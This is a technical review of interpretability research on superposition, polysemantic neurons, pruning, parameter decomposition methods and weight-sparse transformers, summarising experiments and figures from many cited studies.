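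The experiment probably overstates the problem, because the network never saw two features at once and so sharing didn't increase the loss. If features sometimes coincide, sharing increases the loss by p²/3, as in the two-feature example, which puts some pressure on training to separate them. But the increase is tiny for rare features, about 0.0000003 at p = 0.001. The experiment also used an L1 penalty on activations, which few developers do, although Lecomte et al. found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

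*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests an untested way to separate features that share a neuron: duplicate the neuron, halve the output weights, add a little noise to each copy's input weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. If this worked, the extra neuron would help make the network easier to interpret.

The hidden units in all these toy networks can take negative values, which ordinary ReLU neurons cannot. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used ReLU neurons in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their networks received 512 features compressed into 64 dimensions, with about 8 active at a time, and had to recover all 512. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to the individual features.

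With 1,024 neurons, the networks had two for every feature. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some were mostly polysemantic while others had a monosemantic neuron for nearly every feature. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron. Five had two, and the second helped distinguish the feature from interference rather than duplicating the first.

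Jermyn and colleagues steered training towards the clean solutions by starting every neuron with a negative bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs, so that only a strong signal would activate it. Adding neurons increased the number of clean ones, but their share of the layer peaked when there was one neuron per feature, possibly because the widest networks needed longer training. Even the cleanest networks kept some highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions, which made a rough linear correction to the output.

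Extra neurons therefore make a clean solution possible, but whether the network finds it depends on the training procedure. The same can hold for real networks. In a famous case, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. With later architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

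Some apparent sharing may not involve unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron that responds to both a river bank and a savings bank may just be responding to the word "bank", and that measures of superposition can wrongly count this as two concepts sharing a neuron.

### The residual stream or the neurons

A transformer could be short of room in one part but not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features overlap in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. This claim applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity. Linsefors would not expect superposition in either place in a model with spare room, because such a model doesn't have to compress anything.

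The residual stream needs compression far more than an MLP layer does, because it has to carry the results of many layers in fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a problem this causes. Two unrelated features can appear strongly connected because the direction in which one is written to the stream overlaps with the direction from which the other is read. A researcher who understands every feature can therefore still misread the connections between them.

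Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. The remaining reason is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into separate components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This would be expected if neurons aren't overloaded, but the count would also be too low if the method missed or merged components.

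The toy networks with 64 input dimensions give this picture some support. Their input was in heavy superposition, as the stream may be, with eight features per dimension. Nearly every feature could still get its own clean neuron, although many of the layer's other neurons were not clean.

### Computing with overlapping features

The theoretical case for superposition in neurons is strong. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that receives m features, each either on or off, and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

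Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and again subtracts 1, so the neuron switches on if at least two features in its subset are active. The next layer computes whether features 1 and 2 are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons are also connected to, for example, feature 7, so they switch on when 1 and 7 are active but 2 is not. If few features are active at once, these false alarms are rare enough that the average stays close to the right answer. The number of neurons grows only as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. Every neuron in this layer is polysemantic, because it contributes to the AND of every pair in its subset.

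Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights approximately represents all these ANDs, so training wouldn't have to find a special arrangement. If a researcher can read a combination of features from a layer's activations, it may therefore be there only because random layers contain almost every such combination, and the network may never use it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how far this can go. Suppose a layer has to compute M features, each the AND of some pair of inputs. The weights must somehow record which pair belongs to each feature, and in general that takes at least about M log M bits. A layer that maps n numbers to n neurons has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then

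n² ≥ M log M (up to a constant factor)

and n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. With 4,000 neurons, that is on the order of a million. By contrast, the number of features that n dimensions can merely represent, without computing anything, can grow exponentially with n. So even if both kinds of superposition occur, the stream has far more scope for it than the neurons.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit and makes no errors, so many such layers can be stacked. This answers the worry about accumulating noise, at least when very few features are active. But if v features can be active at once, the size of their construction grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m. Leaving out the logarithm, that is 8 for two active features and over 10,000 for ten. This makes Linsefors's claim about error correction plausible for text in which many features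 are active together, but doesn't prove it, since a better construction might be smaller. However, Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques was later found in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

One objection to Linsefors is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set the weights of an MLP block without training so that it stores F facts in a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Earlier experiments found that trained language models come close to that rate. A block with 4,000 neurons that reads from and writes to a stream of 1,000 dimensions has 8 million weights. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, that is enough for about 430,000 facts, or more than 100 per neuron.

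However, a network need not represent each fact as a separate feature. A neuron that represents baseball can help recall the sport of thousands of players and still have one clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. A high ratio of facts to neurons is therefore weak evidence that neurons combine unrelated features.

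The theory shows that neurons can compute in superposition, but not how often training leads them to do so. That affects which part of a model a developer should enlarge to make it easier to interpret. If unrelated features share MLP neurons for lack of room, widening the MLP layers should help. If the residual stream is the bottleneck, adding neurons would leave the misleading connections between features in place, and the neurons themselves might come to respond to more than one feature each. In the networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained, monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature, became scarcer as more features were active at once. Almost none remained when the average number of active features was twice the number of input dimensions.

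## Pruning and weight decomposition after training

Researchers who suspect that a trained network has surplus parts can try deleting them and studying what remains. General pruning deletes weights or components while preserving accuracy on the network's whole task. Task-specific pruning keeps only what one behaviour needs, even if the network loses its other abilities. Parameter decomposition keeps all the weights but rewrites them as a sum of simple components and looks for the few that matter on each input. So far, deleting weights has mostly left networks no easier to interpret. Decomposition looks more promising, but most of the evidence for it comes from small models.

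### Pruning a whole network

The most common method, magnitude pruning, assumes that the smallest weights matter least. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, used it to find out whether training fills whatever room a network has. They trained image classifiers of different widths and then pruned each one as follows:

1. Delete the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer.
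2. Measure accuracy on images held out from training.
3. Repeat until no weights are left.

A network's effective density is the share of weights remaining when pruning has reduced its accuracy by 5%. Schoots and colleagues did not retrain between pruning steps, because they wanted to measure the solution the network had already learned, and retraining might have produced a smaller one.

Their fully connected digit classifiers ranged from hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons to hidden layers of 1,500 and 500, which is 50 times as wide. If every network learned a core of the same size and left the rest idle, the core would make up a rapidly shrinking share of the wider networks. It didn't:

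| Width relative to default | Total weights | Share surviving | Share expected with a fixed core | Weights surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 71% | 100% | about 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 51% | 91% | about 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43% | 43% | about 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39% | 20% | about 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32% | 6% | about 622,000 |

Schoots and colleagues write in their abstract that the prunable proportion of weights is "largely invariant to model size", but the number of surviving weights grew about 37-fold, and the widest network was larger after pruning than the next widest was before it. "Largely invariant" is also generous for these classifiers, since the surviving share fell by more than half. That share stayed nearly constant, at 53% to 55%, only in residual networks, which covered a 20-fold range of widths.

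Wide networks may not need all the weights that survive pruning. In the layer with four equal copies of a ReLU neuron, all the weights are the same size and every copy supplies part of the output, so magnitude pruning without retraining would count all four as part of the core. Complete clones are unlikely in these networks, because Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, and Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with it. But neurons that share a computation without being exact copies would inflate the core in the same way.

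Sager and colleagues used a different pruning method and got the opposite result in modular addition, where the number of neurons they had to keep hardly changed with width. Schoots and colleagues accept that magnitude pruning probably doesn't find the smallest possible subnetwork. They also considered whether wider networks use their extra weights to build neurons with a single meaning, which would make the larger core easier to interpret, but their evidence was inconclusive.

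Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, measured how pruning affects individual units. They thought pruning might make a network easier to interpret, by removing surplus weights that obscure a simpler function, or harder, by forcing the network to compress its concepts. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in rounds. In each round, they deleted 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸) were left, and accuracy had not changed.

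A unit counted as recognisable if the parts of each image where it was most active overlapped with the parts that people had labelled as showing a particular concept, by more than 5% of the two areas combined. Among 2,048 units in the last group of layers, the number of recognisable ones stayed flat through those eight rounds and started to decline only when accuracy did. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally recognisable units were still recognisable, and about 70% of those still stood for the same concept.

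Deleting five out of every six weights therefore neither helped nor hurt interpretability by this measure. But the measure covers only what a unit responds to. The pruned network kept all its units with far fewer connections between them, so it might still have been easier to trace how one unit influences another.

### Fewer weights, equally large circuits

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested that possibility with vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input. Zhang then extracted a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, such as American alligator. A circuit is a small set of nodes (neurons, parts of attention heads and similar units) that reproduces the model's decisions about one class when every other node is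 held at its average value.

At the two levels of pruning, the circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The average circuit's share of the model's nodes rose slightly, from 15.0% without pruning to 15.8% after either level of pruning and ordinary retraining to recover accuracy. Circuits for different classes were no more separate either. The weights did split more cleanly into clusters, which shows that cleaner clusters do not necessarily mean simpler decisions.

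Two controls make this result stronger than a before-and-after comparison. First, Zhang retrained an unpruned model in the same way, which alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points. Pruning to 70% added another 0.58 points. Second, Zhang limited the rescaling step that amplifies whatever remains after an ablation. The same amplification contributes to self-repair in language models, and without the limit it can make pruned circuits look smaller than they are.

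Pruning removed redundancy, but the models' decisions still depended on just as many nodes. When Zhang ablated a random 10% of the nodes, the unpruned model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of their weights pruned kept about half, and those with 90% pruned kept almost none. Zhang suggests that training had already organised the computation around a dense network, and that deleting weights afterwards only thins it out.

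### Masks that isolate one task

For task-specific pruning, researchers can train a mask that decides which weights to keep. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did so in five steps:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of staying, initially 0.9.
3. Run the network on examples of one task, keeping or deleting each weight at random according to its probability.
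4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the error, while a penalty pushes all of them down.
5. Delete every weight whose final probability is below one half.

The mask keeps a weight if deleting it would raise the error by more than it would lower the penalty. The mask must keep or delete each weight entirely, because rescaling weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. Inverting the mask deletes the weights it kept, which shows whether other tasks depend on them.

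Csordás and colleagues used this to check whether networks reuse what they learn. They gave a network four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained it to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The network could have used one adding mechanism for both pairs, but the weights selected by a mask trained on the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the other, the level of guessing. After the researchers deleted those weights, accuracy on the second pair was still 94% in a feedforward network and 100% in a recurrent one, which processes its input over several steps. The networks had learned addition separately for each pair, in almost entirely different weights.

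The recurrent network is better evidence because it could have used one adder twice but didn't. A feedforward network that adds both pairs at once needs two adders, so Csordás and colleagues had to feed it one pair at a time to make sharing possible.

Unlike clones and backups, these two adders each handle their own inputs, and deleting either one makes a sum come out wrong. They still make the description of the network longer than necessary. The masks show that the adders use separate weights, but the researcher has to work out that both sets of weights do the same thing.

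Another experiment links this duplication to spare capacity. Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. After each task, they froze the weights it used, except those in the first layer. The tasks could have shared almost all their other weights, because a new first layer could have unscrambled the pixels for the existing later layers. Instead, the network mostly learned each new task with unused weights while any remained. Sharing became common only once a layer was full, and it was clearest in the last layer, which has the fewest weights.

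Here, the network learned the same function repeatedly because it had spare capacity, and it had to reuse one copy when capacity was scarce. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, which presents all the examples together and freezes nothing.

### Pruning the connections of a large model

A mask over billions of individual weights would leave a researcher with a very long list. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, pruned the connections between components instead. A component such as an attention head reads the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so each term in that sum can have its own switch:

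input to i = Σ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

Here yⱼ is the output of component j on the current text, and ỹⱼ is its output on an altered text with a different answer. The connection, or edge, carries its normal signal when the switch zⱼᵢ is 1 and the signal from the altered text when zⱼᵢ is 0. Training sets as many switches as possible to 0 while keeping the predictions close to those of the full model.

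Edge pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 small for naming the right person that was as faithful as an earlier search method's and had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that Bhaskar and colleagues had compiled from known programs. They then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code with 13 billion parameters, as it evaluated logical expressions such as "(not False) and False", either from an instruction or from a few worked examples.

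| Circuit in CodeLlama-13B | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each of the two circuits keeps less than 0.04% of the model's edges. They overlap enough to suggest that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, which would be hard to discover from the full model.

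The small share doesn't measure the model's surplus, though, because most of the deleted edges presumably serve other tasks. A circuit of 1,041 edges may also still be hard to interpret, because each edge carries a list of numbers between two components, and the components keep all their dense internal weights and any polysemantic neurons. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the circuit and say that interpreting all of it would be challenging. The penalty on edges also tends to remove backups, so the surviving circuit may be one of several.

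### When the simplified model stops matching

A simplified model can match the original on test data but behave differently on other inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this in small transformers trained to close brackets in the right order. The training data contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the trained model's second layer attended to the most recent bracket that was still open.

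Friedman and colleagues compressed the numbers that determine this attention to four dimensions. On new sentences with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

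Another simplification caused the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, which is how someone might summarise the algorithm in words. On sentences nested deeper than any in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. The summary leaves out some imprecision that affects what the original model does.

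A likely reason for the first kind of failure is that simplification favours whatever varies most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four directions.

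Neither experiment involved pruning, but Csordás and colleagues saw a similar failure with their masks. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the full networks learned all the combinations. They then trained a mask on a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In a recurrent network, the mask deleted almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the pruned network did much worse on the combinations left out of that set. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had stored patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. If so, the mask correctly showed how the network stored the combinations, but the pruned network's performance was still a poor guide to what the full network could do.

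Despite this objection, some pruned circuits may be real. Zhang tested more than whether circuits reproduce the model's outputs. After finding class circuits in an unpruned vision transformer, Zhang pruned 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit. With Wanda pruning, this undid 93% of the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored that class's circuit. The circuits could therefore be used to predict the effect of damage that played no part in finding them. However, the test used ordinary images, so it doesn't show that the circuits would also pass on unfamiliar ones.

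### Splitting the weights instead of deleting them

Parameter decomposition keeps the whole network and splits its weights into components that add up to the original weights. A neuron-by-neuron description also does this, but it is long and its parts may be polysemantic. Researchers look for components that are simple and only occasionally needed, so that they can explain any one output with a few of them.

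Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper and more reliable with a version called SPD. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and applied it to a language model. All three methods train the components with losses that pursue the same aims in different ways:

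| Aim | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components add up to the original weights | Penalty on the squared difference | Same | An extra component holds any remainder, with a penalty on its size |
| Few components per input | Only the highest-scoring components run | Penalty on each component's estimated importance | Same |
| Output survives without the others | Others removed all at once | Others removed by random amounts | Random amounts, plus the amounts that do most damage |
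| Each component is simple | Penalty on complicated weight matrices | Each component reads one direction and writes one | Same, plus a penalty on components that matter often |

APD runs the network once and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network again with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The method has three practical drawbacks. Every component is as large as the whole network, the researcher has to guess k in advance, and gradients can be a poor guide to what a component does.

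SPD solves the size problem by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how strongly its input points in the direction v_c and writes the result in the direction u_c. Strictly speaking, these are subcomponents, because a mechanism that spans several layers or directions needs more than one. In place of k, a small network estimates each piece's causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). SPD then multiplies the piece by

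m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece always stays at full strength, while an unneeded one can take any strength from zero to full. Training requires the output to stay the same throughout, and a penalty on g pushes the estimates as low as that requirement allows.

These losses handle duplicate neurons well. In the earlier example of four copies of ReLU(x), each with an input weight of ½, a single rank-one piece can read x and write ½ to all four neurons. If each neuron had its own piece instead, all four pieces would be essential whenever x is positive, because removing any of them lowers the output by a quarter. Their importances would add up to 4, compared with 1 for the single piece, so the penalty favours merging them. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument about splitting one piece into two. Neurons that carry different blends of the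 same features should also be separable, as long as the features matter on different inputs. The researcher doesn't have to know in advance which neurons belong together.

### Testing for hidden cancellations

Removing all the apparently unneeded components at once, as APD does, is a weak test of whether they matter. If one component adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, even though removing either one alone would change the output by 1. The two might not cancel on other inputs, so an explanation that omits both could fail there.

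Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey therefore require that removing the unneeded components, fully or partly and in any combination, preserve the output. Under this rule, both cancelling components count as important. There are too many combinations to test, and random sampling may miss the rare ones that break the model, so VPD also searches for the removals that cause the largest error and trains to reduce that error.

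This is the most direct reply to Friedman and colleagues, because it rejects explanations that match the original model only under one convenient simplification. VPD's developers argue in a LessWrong post announcing the method that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks most other methods find. VPD tests many alterations of the weights, but on inputs from the training distribution, so an unusual input could still depend on components the method judged unnecessary on ordinary text.

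### What the components recovered

Researchers tested the early methods on toy networks with known mechanisms. In a network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions, though they were about 6% too weak. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x). They gave APD 130 components so that some could go unused, and it found one for each of the 100 functions, although some components partly represented a second function. Results were similar when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, with single components spanning both.

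SPD recovered the known mechanisms without weakening them in all of APD's test networks. It also recovered the mechanisms in two harder networks where APD failed. However, the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together, which they would not know in a real model.

VPD was the first of the three to decompose a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the subcomponents it found had recognisable roles. Some in the attention layers spanned several heads, which would explain why individual heads can be hard to interpret. The developers used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emoticons. In a later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better when it changed only one subcomponent, labelled as relating to German. These successful edits are some evidence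 that the subcomponents are real, but they cover very few of the subcomponents.

The number of components in use can indicate whether a layer has too many neurons or too few. The simplest rank-one decomposition of an MLP's input weights has one component per neuron, so the neuron count is a natural benchmark. A layer should need fewer components than neurons if it is full of duplicate neurons, as with the four ReLU copies, and more if it computes in superposition, as in the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons.

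Linsefors cited the low component count as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons. The count is also consistent with some neurons duplicating each other or working as groups, but it doesn't prove excess capacity, because the penalties push the count down and some of the weights can end up in the remainder.

VPD is also likely to merge distinct mechanisms if they always operate together. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expects the method to work poorly if a layer contains many circuits that are active at every position of every text, but much better if each circuit is sometimes inactive. Synchronised neurons, which activate for exactly the same inputs, pose a similar problem. The frequency groups in a modular-addition network would also be hard to separate, since every group contributes to every sum.

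### Sparse factors for existing models

Training a decomposition like VPD takes a lot of data. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a faster method in August 2026. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over typical inputs h, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

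Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The algorithm alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed. The decomposition is simple because each unit has few connections. Unlike VPD, the algorithm doesn't require that only a few units be active on each input.

Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small took a few thousand tokens, compared with roughly a million for competing methods. Yan and colleagues then extracted circuits for four tasks, including the name task, and compared them with circuits from a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block using features that are rarely active. The sparse factors needed fewer edges to reproduce each behaviour with the same accuracy. The same was true for single matrices in larger models, up to one with 27 billion parameters. The sparse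 factors also did better than a modified version of VPD. The original VPD didn't approximate the matrix accurately enough for a fair comparison in the study's set-up.

Edge counts favour this method partly by design. In GPT-2 small, an ordinary rank-one unit in an MLP's output matrix can read from 3,072 neurons and write to 768 dimensions, so it counts as 3,840 edges, while a sparse unit has far fewer. Yan and colleagues ran two controls that split the matrix exactly into dense units, and both needed more edges. This confirms that the circuits are small because the units are sparse, but it doesn't show that people find them easier to understand. Yan and colleagues also report smaller circuits when they count units instead of edges.

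In one experiment, the method used 9,208 units across 12 MLP output matrices, or about 767 per matrix, a quarter of the number of neurons. This count is weak evidence of surplus neurons, because a matrix that writes to 768 dimensions never needs more than 768 rank-one units, however many neurons feed into it.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. Errors accumulated from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned the nonzero entries without adding any connections. The result had 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third of the original number in those matrices, and a loss of 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of weights, but it needed 2.9 billion training tokens instead of 21 million. The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two of the four tasks. On the other two tasks, ablating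 the circuits they found in the sparsely trained model did little or no damage.

There is less evidence that the units are meaningful. Yan and colleagues examined six prominent units in a circuit that compares years. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, but the researchers warn against assuming that each unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.

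## Training with sparse weights

Because deleting weights after training mostly leaves circuits as large as before, researchers have also tried limiting connections during training. In 2025, a team at OpenAI did this with small language models whose weights are nearly all exactly zero. They also varied the number of neurons separately from the number of connections. The two normally grow together, so this is an unusually direct test of whether size itself makes networks hard to interpret.

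### Earlier attempts to train for interpretability

In Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), researchers left the weights alone and changed the neurons. They gave MLP neurons an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

output of neuron i = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a layer of four neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the others have inputs of 1, the first outputs about 3.5 and the others about 0.04 each. If all four have inputs of 1, each outputs 0.25. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, which creates pressure during training for features to have their own neurons.

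In blinded tests, evaluators quickly found a clear hypothesis about what activates the neuron for 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models with about the same loss. The gain was smaller in the largest models. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a commentary on the work, notes that there seem to have been only three evaluators.

Anthropic's researchers also suspected that the change hid other features. Their models rescaled each layer's output, which could restore a feature spread across several neurons to full strength whenever no feature with its own neuron was active. Anyone reading the neurons' activations would miss such features. The researchers concluded that there was "no free lunch", because the change may have made some features clearer by hiding others.

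Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, penalised connections instead. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and adds a cost to the training loss:

λ Σ d|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the lengths were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty, which, unlike weight decay, favours merging copies of a neuron. Including the lengths also encourages neurons that work together to sit close together. The method occasionally swaps neurons within a layer to shorten their connections without changing what the network computes.

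A network trained this way to add modulo 59 split into three modules, visible in a drawing of its connections. Two of them placed the numbers on circles. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. All three remained even though training penalized every connection, which fits the earlier evidence that the frequency groups in modular addition are not spare copies of each other.

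The method reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, but it raised the error on one symbolic formula about tenfold. The drawings also make the networks look sparser than they are. An L1 penalty leaves many small weights, and although Liu and colleagues drew every weight, the lines for the smallest ones are too faint to see.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. They trained transformers on Python code and added a second part to each training step:

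1. Update all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

Training starts with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allowed only 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero at most points in the network.

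A hard limit on nonzero weights discourages duplicate neurons. In the ReLU example, one neuron needs two nonzero weights, while four equal copies need eight. A dense model already has those six extra weights, but in a sparse model they would have to come from another computation.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one task, it must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right token depends on whether the program defined a variable as a set or a string. For each task, they trained a mask, as in task-specific pruning, to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They fixed every deleted node at its average activation.

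A node here is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or the place where a layer reads or writes a single channel of the residual stream (one entry in a token's list of numbers). An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model had no complete backup elsewhere.

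Counting edges gives sparse models an advantage, because any two of their nodes are less likely to be linked. This is why circuits had fewer weights in Zhang's pruned vision transformers. However, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in small sparse models on two of three language tasks. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

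### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on one attention head. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, attends most where they match, and copies a value from there. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
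2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so it always looks for a quotation mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's sign to the current token. A positive sign favours a double closing mark and a negative sign favours a single one.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could find such a circuit by following its edges, without knowing the task in advance. They also report that some, but not all, of its nodes keep a single meaning throughout the training data.

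A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages that channel's activity. A head in layer 4 then compares this average with a threshold. A high average means the list is nested and needs two closing brackets.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count. If the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two brackets in 100 tokens give 0.02. If this description is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. The researchers also caused the opposite error in the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

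These predictions are better evidence than a low loss on the original task, because they concern inputs that Gao and colleagues did not use to find the circuit. The dense models' failure suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although other mechanisms could cause the same failure.

The description is somewhat simplified by hand and omits 11 of the circuit's attention channels and 48 of its MLP neurons. Some of these were redundant, because attention in layer 3 repeated much of layer 2's computation and wrote to the same channel. Gao and colleagues deleted layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate.

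They justified this merger with a test on ordinary code. Removing the layer 3 contribution raised the loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's output raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of the contribution was redundant. Some duplication can survive even when connections are scarce. Gao and colleagues also warn that merging nodes by hand can hide superposition.

Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The third circuit tracks a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers consider this account partial.

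### More neurons with the same number of connections

Gao and colleagues found that allowing fewer nonzero weights, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability.

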